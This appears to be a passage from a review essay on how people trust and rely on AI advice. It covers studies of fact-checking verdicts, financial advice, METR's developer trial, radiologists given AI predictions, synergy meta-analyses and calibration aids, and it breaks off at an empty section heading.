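*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared reported trust with people's responses to particular pieces of advice. In the study, 208 people considered eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right on four of the claims.

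Afterwards, participants rated ten statements about the AI's competence, honesty and good intentions, and about their own willingness to depend on it. Their ratings added up to a trust score between 10 and 50. People with higher scores tended to use the AI's verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores and use of the verdicts shared about 18% of their variation.

The paper's regression implies that a person with a trust score ten points higher used the verdicts about nine percentage points more often, or less than one extra claim in eight. Whether the verdict was right made a much bigger difference. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

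However, the paper also reports that trust and use of the verdicts had a *negative* correlation within each group.

| Group | Average trust score | Verdicts used | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 33.4 | 52% | −0.35 |
| Explanation of verdict | 33.9 | 58% | −0.17 |
| No explanation | 32.0 | 54% | −0.35 |
| Everyone | 33.1 | 55% | 0.425 |

A correlation can change sign in this way when researchers pool groups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that within each group the more trusting people used the verdicts less, but one group had much higher trust than the others and also used the verdicts much more. The difference between the groups could then outweigh the pattern inside them. The size of this effect depends on how far apart the groups are:

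overall correlation = B × √(t × u) + W × √((1 − t) × (1 − u))

Here t and u are the shares of the variation in trust and in use that lie between the groups, B is the correlation between the group averages, and W is the correlation within groups. The reported averages and tests imply that t is about 0.009 and u about 0.017, so the groups in this experiment were very similar in both trust and use. With W at −0.29, the average of the correlations within the three groups, the overall correlation could be no higher than −0.27 even if B were 1.

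Pooling therefore can't explain the reversal, and either the overall figure or the group figures must be wrong. The group figures are more likely to be wrong, because the overall correlation is consistent with the slope, standard error and share of variation that the paper reports for the same relationship. Warren and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.29 between trust and use of the source documents, which is exactly the average of the three group figures. Those figures may be the group correlations for the documents, printed under the wrong heading, but this is only a guess.

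*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the experiment with the same numbers, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The thesis renames the trust score "subjective reliance", which fits statements such as "I would not hesitate to use the information", because people rating them are predicting their own behaviour. Some of the positive correlation may therefore come from people describing what they had just done.

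Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the correlation of 0.425 could mean that trust shaped their decisions or that their decisions shaped their trust. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that low trust led to checking. Another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy after its verdict contradicted the documents, so for this person the checking came first.

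Ratings of usefulness were even less related to whether people followed the advice. Participants who read an explanation of the verdict rated it 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.7 among those who saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 57% of those with an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those with an explanation of the uncertainty. People seem to have relied on the explanations in place of some of the reading, without becoming more willing to accept the verdict.

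### Choosing an advisor and following its advice

People's preference for human advice can disappear once they see the advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people made investment decisions with money at stake. Those advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often, and were more satisfied with them, than those advised by a financial professional. But when participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. The paper suggests they were unsure what an AI could do until they saw its recommendations. The advantage of the AI's advice shrank when people saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

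Kappes and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in investment experiments with over 1,250 people. Most participants said they preferred human advice, but they moved their decisions as far towards an AI's advice as towards a human's. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two early experiments, with 138 and 578 people, in which participants stated which kind of advisor they preferred and then played an investment game for money with advice from an AI or a human. One experiment had 32 rounds and the other had 26. Musso's conference abstract, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, covers the same 716 people. They are probably among the participants in the 2026 paper, so the three accounts are best treated as one piece of research.

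A stated preference for human advisors could still affect how many people use AI advice, even if it has no effect on those who receive it. People in these experiments received AI advice whether or not they wanted it. Outside the laboratory, someone who prefers a human advisor may never ask the AI, even if they would have followed its advice.

People can also report more trust in an AI without acting differently. In experiments by Cheung and colleagues (2026), people rated AI advisors as more trustworthy, but their donations did not change. Donations also depend on income and values, so a change in trust alone may have little effect on them.

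The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarizes a meta-analysis that found the same kind of gap more widely. People who only evaluated advice considered an AI's as valid as a human's, but those who had to decide whether to act on it preferred the human's. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human-recommended ones but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human had recommended.

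This is the reverse of the investment results, where people preferred the human in advance but then followed the AI at least as much. Stakes may explain some of the difference. The meta-analysis found that people are more open to AI advice when little depends on it or when the decision feels remote, and an investment game in an online experiment is less risky and less personal than a health plan. The questions also differed, because people rated the quality of a finished health plan but said which investment advisor they would rather have. Measured attitudes towards AI advice can therefore be favourable or unfavourable depending on what researchers ask.

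In other experiments, attitudes matched behaviour. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) gave 3,600 Americans an analyst's stock-market forecast and measured how far they revised their own expectations. Participants revised their expectations less when the analyst had used AI, and they considered such forecasts less credible. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the AI forecasts. The opinion and the behaviour in this study concerned the same forecast, whereas Kappes and colleagues compared a general preference with responses to many separate pieces of advice.

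Giving people an obvious reason to distrust an advisor can also fail to change their behaviour. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let people discuss two index funds with a chatbot, one strictly better than the other. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, that share fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. Human advisors who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence. Warning people about an advisor's motives may lower their opinion of the advisor without helping them find the flaw in a particular argument.

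Advice can lower people's confidence even when they reject it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment in which 440 people received computer advice that contradicted their own judgement. People who believed the advice came from an AI were less confident afterwards, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Those who rejected it would seem uninfluenced if we looked only at whether they changed their answers. But someone who has lost confidence in a right answer may abandon it the next time anyone disagrees, or spend time on unnecessary checks.

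### When attitudes predict who finds the errors

Beck and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link between attitudes and performance. They had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task and correct the wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

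The task was unusually well suited to detecting an effect of attitudes on behaviour. Participants made the same decision repeatedly, so small differences in their willingness to accept a suggestion could add up. They also had no human advisor and no easy way to avoid the AI. In an investment game or a donation decision, many factors besides people's opinion of the AI influence what they choose.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a correction took. When participants had to supply the right answer for each error they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. They therefore accepted some suggestions to avoid work, whether or not they believed the AI, and an employer who counted accepted suggestions as a sign of trust would misjudge them.

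The researchers didn't assign anyone an attitude, so the sceptics may have done better for other reasons, such as being more careful in general. Scepticism like theirs would also do more harm than good with an AI that is rarely wrong, such as the face-matching algorithm.

### Felt and measured usefulness

The technology acceptance model treats usefulness as a belief, and Davis never claimed the belief had to be accurate. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested the accuracy of such beliefs in a trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools, and the developers reported how long the work took.

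| For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
| What METR measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The estimate of the slowdown is rough (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speed-up they believed in. Months of experience on real tasks had hardly changed their initial expectation.

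A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, so they never see how long the alternative would have taken. They have to judge by other signs, such as how much they typed or how tiring the work was. If AI replaces ten minutes of typing with fifteen minutes of reading and correcting, the work may feel easier although it takes longer. People may also value the lower effort for its own sake, which would make the tool useful to them even when it doesn't save time.

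The trial also shows that people can use a tool and consider it useful overall while rejecting most of its output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and some of the lost time went into reviewing code that they then discarded.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered both estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

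Those refusals are good evidence for the technology acceptance model. Developers who found AI useful gave up paid work rather than do without it, so perceived usefulness predicted use. But the model predicts the same behaviour whether the perception is right or wrong. In early 2025, the developers' belief that AI was useful was a poor guide to whether it would save them time, even though it predicted well whether they would use it.

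In an experiment presented at the CHI conference in 2024, Kloft and colleagues told people that an AI would adapt the display while they tried to tell letters apart, although there was no AI. Some participants read that the AI would improve their performance, and others that it would make it worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and a second experiment confirmed that a negative description didn't lower expectations.

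They also did slightly better when they believed the AI was there, apparently because they gathered more information before answering. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the expectations. If the improvement is real, some of any gain measured by comparing people's work before and after a new tool arrives could come from their own extra care. Randomly giving the tool to only some staff wouldn't remove the problem, because both groups would know who had it.

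In the film-question experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues, people who were given bad AI advice felt far more confident but got fewer questions right. They had no results to correct their impression, just as METR's developers had no second version of each task to compare with.

### Why ratings and choices differ

Trust questionnaires usually ask about a system as a whole, but people decide whether to follow one piece of advice at a time. General attitudes are poor predictors of specific acts. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57. By the same logic, doctors' answers to "How likely are you to accept this diagnosis?" should predict their decisions better than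 their answers to "Do you trust the AI?"

Trust also correlates more strongly with how often people follow advice over many choices than with any single decision. In the fact-checking experiment, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with the share of eight verdicts that people used. The reported figures imply a correlation of only about 0.17 with a decision about a single claim, because so much depended on the claim itself. A trust score can therefore help to identify employees who accept more advice than others over a year, but it is very little help in predicting whether one of them will accept the next recommendation.

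Questionnaires can also measure the wrong kind of trust. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic* reports on research by Hermann and Alberhasky, who compared investment advice from an AI with advice from a romantic partner. People's feeling that the advisor cared about them predicted their decisions better than their trust in its ability to analyse data. People generally preferred their partner's advice, but giving the AI a name narrowed the gap. A questionnaire limited to competence would have missed the stronger predictor. It could also give a false impression of safety, because a name can make an AI's advice more appealing without making it more accurate.

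Trust changes with experience, so it matters when researchers measure it. A rating taken before people have seen any advice reflects what they have heard about AI, as in the investment experiments, where preferences predicted later behaviour poorly. A rating taken afterwards may partly reflect how people have already responded to the advice, as in the fact-checking experiment. In Davis and his colleagues' word-processor study, the correlation between intention and use nearly doubled when they measured intention at the end instead of the start. To test whether trust leads to reliance, researchers would have to measure trust shortly before a decision, and ideally change it without changing the advice.

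Finally, a decision can put someone's money or health at risk in a way that a rating does not. Small payments don't seem to bring ratings and behaviour closer together, since Yin and colleagues found that bonuses of a few dollars had no detectable effect on reported trust or reliance. Larger stakes could lead people to rely on advice more or less than their ratings suggest. A patient may say that an AI's advice is excellent and still want a doctor to confirm it, while someone like the judge in Eckhardt and colleagues' example may follow a system they distrust.

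## What mistaken beliefs do to the results of human-AI teams

A person can know how good an AI is overall and still use its advice badly. Suppose a user and an AI judge 100 cases with two possible answers, each correct in 50 cases.

| Kind of case | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|
| First kind (50 cases) | 48 | 30 |
| Second kind (50 cases) | 32 | 40 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 70 |

The user's final accuracy depends on where they follow the AI.

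| Policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow the AI on the first kind only | 88% |
| Always follow the AI | 80% |
| Never follow the AI | 70% |
| Follow the AI on the second kind only | 62% |

A user who knows both overall accuracies, but nothing about the two kinds, should always follow the AI and will be right 80% of the time, eight points below the best result. A user who wrongly thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time never follows it and ends up 18 points below the best result. Ten of those points are lost because the user underestimates the AI overall, and a correct accuracy figure could recover them. Recovering the other eight requires knowing where the AI is weak, which an overall figure doesn't show.

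The user in the last row wrongly expects the AI to do better on the second kind than on the first, and does worse than someone who ignores the AI. A user can make this mistake even while knowing both overall accuracies exactly. People who judge an AI by human standards could easily make it, because they would expect the AI to struggle on the first kind, which they find harder themselves.

### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

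Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways users lose accuracy. A user can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases. They start from an ideal decision-maker who sees the user's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each is to be right on every case, and picks the likelier one. They then calculate the best score this decision-maker could reach if it switched to the AI's answer as often as the real user did.

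reliance loss = (best score − best score at the user's switch fraction) / value of combining

discrimination loss = (best score at the user's switch fraction − user's score) / value of combining

The value of combining the user and the AI is the best score minus the score of whichever does better alone. In the example, this value is eight points. If errors are independent within each kind of case, the user and the AI disagree on about 41 cases, split almost equally between the two kinds, so the ideal switch fraction is about 50%. The table gives the losses in percentage points, before dividing by the eight points.

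| When the user follows the AI in a disagreement | Switch fraction | Final accuracy | Lost through the wrong rate | Lost through the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 80% | 8 | 0 |
| In a random three quarters | 75% | 77.5% | 4 | 6.5 |
| In a random half | 50% | 75% | 0 | 13 |
| On the second kind only | 50% | 62% | 0 | 26 |
| Never | 0% | 70% | 18 | 0 |

The user who follows the AI in a random half of disagreements has the ideal switch fraction but does worse than the one who always follows it. Telling the user in the first row to "rely on the AI less" would therefore harm them unless they also learned in which disagreements to do so.

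The labels describe behaviour, not the beliefs behind it. The user in the first row loses eight points because they don't know about the two kinds. Yet the measure counts all eight as reliance loss, because a user who switches every time never chooses which cases to switch on and so can't choose the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues accept that a remedy for one loss will usually affect the other.

The split resolves a contradiction in the ordinary measures. The user in the running example accepted most of the wrong advice and rejected little of the right advice, which looks like over-reliance. But the user would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. On Guo and colleagues' definition, a user who knows only the two overall accuracies in that example is under-relying, and the accepted errors result from following an AI that is usually right.

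Guo and colleagues applied their measure to three published experiments. In one, from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but gained only a small part of what was possible. Bansal's team suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would. But Guo and colleagues found that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on.

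The size of that loss depends on a demanding benchmark. In the main analysis, the ideal decision-maker in effect picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has given it. In the example above, that would raise the best score from 88% to almost 96%, which no real user could reach without hindsight. A second version of the analysis avoided this problem by grouping similar cases together, and led to the same conclusions. The finding about which loss was larger is therefore more reliable than the estimates of their size.

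In the second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was consistently better than the participants, so there was almost nothing to gain from combining their judgments. Guo and colleagues consider the experiment's design poorly suited to studying whether people and AI complement each other. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice lost less performance than the others by following it too often or too rarely, but slightly more by following it in the wrong cases.

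### Synergy across a hundred experiments

The broadest evidence on synergy comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. The paper measures differences in *Hedges' g*, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. If individual scores typically vary by ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone.

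| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better one alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice clearly helped people, but on average it would have been better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Results varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to any particular system.

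Team results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single paper, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

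That may be true, but reluctance to switch could produce the same pattern without any difference in judgement, because it does more harm when the AI is more accurate than the user. Suppose a user switches to the AI's answer in half of the cases where only the AI is right and a quarter of those where only the user is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, with independent errors, the user's final answers are right 78.5% of the time, less often than the AI's. If the user is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the same switching rates give 81%, which is better than the user alone.

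The result also depended on the type of task, with g at −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. This difference was significant, but the gain for creative tasks was not, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48 based on only 34 results. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no detectable effect on synergy.

In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore show how well people use AI advice, not how well people and AI could perform if they worked together in some other way. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither a human nor an AI could do alone, where working together might help most.

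### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can't learn where an AI is weak without seeing results, and few of these experiments showed them any. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical experiment had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Berger and colleagues count only 10 papers that gave outcome feedback, although their list includes 11.

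They estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, each of which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the assumptions of the analysis.

| Experiments | g without feedback | g with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
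| Without AI explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval was wide and included zero. The difference between the two was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. There is a good case that synergy was higher with feedback when people saw explanations, but the results don't yet show that the team reliably beats the better of the human or the AI alone.

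The figure of −0.31 compares people who had advice and explanations with the better of the human and the AI, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people worse. Haag's review compared people who had both with people who had the advice alone and found a very small gain.

Berger and colleagues' account is plausible. An AI's explanations give users something to connect with its errors, such as a type of argument that often turns out to be wrong, but only if users learn which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues' randomized experiment, which measured persuasion rather than synergy, supports part of this, since students responded to an AI's record only when they saw the correct answers.

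The comparison can't show that feedback caused the higher synergy, because none of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The experiments with feedback may also have used different tasks, AIs or participants. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results in at most five papers. In one of these, Bansal and colleagues (2021) deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which alone makes synergy easier to reach than with a much more accurate AI.

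Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of Vaccaro's other factors included, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But with so few papers, such adjustments can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other features of the studies that provided it. The true benefit of feedback could also be larger than the estimate, because most of the papers averaged over all trials, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything.

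### Radiologists with a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how professionals' beliefs about single cases go wrong. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI could not see. Some radiologists assessed the same patient both with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The paper's first version, released in July 2023, reported the same main findings from 180 radiologists.

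The radiologists estimated the probability that each condition was present. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers compared the estimates with a standard based on the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with other experts.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their assessments moved about 18% closer to them. But on average, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, while seeing the clinical history did.

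The average effect was about zero because gains and losses offset each other. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

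new log odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from own reading

A perfectly rational radiologist would have b and d equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction adds new evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The probability should rise to 50%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 30%.

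The kind of double counting that Kong and colleagues modelled can explain the harm. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because moving a judgement slightly in the right direction never makes the decision worse.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist and an AI both put the chance at 30% because of the same shadow on an image. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at about 30%. But with the estimated weights, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will move up to about 40%, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. This matches the data, in which uncertain AI predictions tended to raise the radiologists' estimates.

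In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction on its own pointed one way, but the information it added to the radiologist's own reading pointed the other way. In these cases, showing the prediction moved radiologists further from the standard, as the model implies. It moved them closer in the 25.1% of assessments where the model implied a clear benefit. In the rest, where the model allowed for either benefit or harm, showing the prediction did slight harm.

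Mistaken views of the AI's overall accuracy probably explain little of this. Before they began, the radiologists read about the AI's performance in earlier tests and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of those who answered a later survey item thought it inaccurate. They resemble the user who knows the averages but still follows the advice on the wrong cases, except that they also gave the advice too little weight.

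Other research on doctors has found both errors. In *AI adoption by human experts*, primary care physicians changed their beliefs 41% less after an AI prediction than after an equally accurate dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. When a second signal repeated the AI's prediction, they counted the same information twice. The weight of 0.26 is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for people answering multiple-choice questions.

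AI advice can also distract people from information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which clinical history improved radiologists' assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, their assessments moved furthest from the benchmark in those same cases. It is rational to rely somewhat less on the history, since the AI's prediction makes other evidence less necessary, but that can't justify moving away from the right answer.

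Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and should rarely have a radiologist decide after seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the hospital should show them the prediction in many more cases.

### When the AI is better than most users

Most of this evidence comes from AI that was only moderately ahead of people, or behind them. As an AI improves, it becomes harder for a user to add anything by overruling it. To beat an AI that is right with probability p, a user who is right with probability q must be more likely to keep their own answer when it is right than when the AI's is. With two options and independent errors, the first rate must exceed the second by a factor of

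p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

The table shows this factor for a user who is right 70% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Only the AI right, per 100 cases | Only the user right, per 100 cases | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 27 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 0.7 | 42 |

People judging hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' study reached a factor of only about 1.02. Students who argued with a chatbot in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, without seeing results, reached about 2.7, which would be enough to improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time but not on one that is right 90% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it shows how quickly the required factor exceeds what people have achieved as the AI becomes more accurate.

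An update to an AI can cause a user's old beliefs to lower the team's accuracy, even if it introduces no new errors. Suppose a new version of the AI in the first example gets 49 of the first kind right and 45 of the second. A user who always follows it now gets 94% right. A user who has learned to overrule it on the second kind, and keeps doing so, gets 89%. Sorting the cases this way raised accuracy by eight points with the old version but lowers it by five with the new one.

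Recent experiments with language models have mostly found similar results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people and an AI on 1,886 questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% correctly. Replacing its answers with human ones where its confidence was low raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between the human and AI answers would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

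On questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of that gain came from people adopting the AI's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

Better AI may also make people check less. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The review concludes that human involvement has repeatedly lowered accuracy when the AI is already stronger on a decision with a checkable answer, unless someone designed the collaboration with care. Consistent with this, most people who had the AI's help in Caplin and colleagues' photograph experiment would have done better by copying it.

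People can still improve a team's results when the AI is more accurate than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that on a fact-checking task, dividing the questions between people and an AI according to confidence gave 90.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The people's own accuracy had risen with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, and AI assistance that had once helped them no longer did. The gain came from having people and the AI answer different questions, so people didn't have to judge the AI's advice.

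The strongest counter-evidence comes from people who answered questions with a chatbot. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone were right on 55.5% of questions and GPT-4o alone on 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Under the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, people working with an AI that far ahead of them should have done worse than the AI alone. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. A user who can question an AI, supply missing information or ask it to try again has more ways to help than one who can only accept or reject a recommendation.

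That result is a good reason not to assume that every use of AI brings the losses seen on yes-or-no decisions. It is weaker evidence about the best models of 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and left room for people to improve on 29% of the questions. A user who knows something the AI has not seen, such as a patient's history or the user's own circumstances, may still be able to correct a much better model. When the AI has the same information as the user and is right far more often, most people would probably do better to follow it every time than to decide case by case.

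## Ways to bring reliance into line with performance

Deciding case by case whether to follow an AI is useful only to people who can tell its good advice from its bad. Designers have tried to help by teaching users where the AI is weak, making them think before they accept an answer, and changing the advice when users seem to trust it too much or too little.

Any of these measures can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The user in the running example switches to right advice in 15 cases and to wrong advice in 7. A warning that made this user half as likely to switch would prevent 3.5 mistakes but also 7.5 corrections. It would reduce over-reliance but also lower final accuracy from 78% to 74%. A measure helps this user only if it prevents more bad switches than good ones, so a fall in over-reliance alone doesn't show that it works.

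### Telling users where the AI is weak

Users can't tell from an AI's overall accuracy which advice to reject, but they might be able to from its accuracy on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 Americans, who guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from a model that was right on 80% of the cases. Participants practised on ten cases, then judged 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

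The researchers trained a decision tree to predict which cases the model would get wrong. The tree sorted the cases into groups with similar features, and the researchers calculated how often the model was right in each group. Some participants saw the accuracy for the case's group beside each recommendation, and others saw the model's confidence score instead.

The last three columns of the table show the odds of following the advice relative to those of people who saw only the recommendation. The confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases are labeled "low" if below 80% and "high" if above it.

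| Help from the AI | Average score | Right advice | Wrong advice, low figure | Wrong advice, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| With confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and slightly better than the model alone. Their gain came mainly from accepting more correct advice. The researchers had chosen the eight wrong recommendations so that half had low figures and half had high ones. People were more likely to reject wrong advice when the figure was low and more likely to accept it when the figure was high. These effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group accepted clearly less wrong advice overall than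 people who saw only the recommendation. In ordinary use, the benefit would depend on how many of the AI's errors come with a low figure.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy on similar cases helps people calibrate their trust slightly better than a confidence score does. The evidence is weak because the differences in compliance were not significant and the confidence group had the higher average score. The tree also predicted the first model's mistakes with only 66% accuracy. The extra information made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI or how well they thought it knew its own limits.

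Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance when an operator had to control a changing process (*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*). Berger and colleagues expect such guidance to be particularly useful when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases, as in the example with two kinds of cases, where knowing the AI's weak spot made a difference of eight percentage points.

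Designers can also explain an AI's limits before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain rate 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw examples of confident assessments, a second saw unconfident ones, a third saw one of each, and a fourth saw none. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

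This last disclosure was the only one that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of single assessments matched the AI's performance. But which set of 15 cases people saw explained far more of the variation than anything they had read beforehand. Their ratings also didn't become better calibrated as they went along, which is unsurprising because they never saw the correct diagnoses. Participants only rated the assessments, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would have changed their decisions.

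Warnings about an AI's confidence scores can lower trust even when they should raise it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some users got help spotting that an AI's scores were too high or too low. When the scores were too low, 76% of these users noticed. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was about one standard deviation lower than in an earlier experiment without this help, which is sensible. But trust in the underconfident AI also fell, even though its answers were better than its scores implied. People may have treated any fault in the scores as a reason to distrust the whole system.

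### Making people decide first, wait or check

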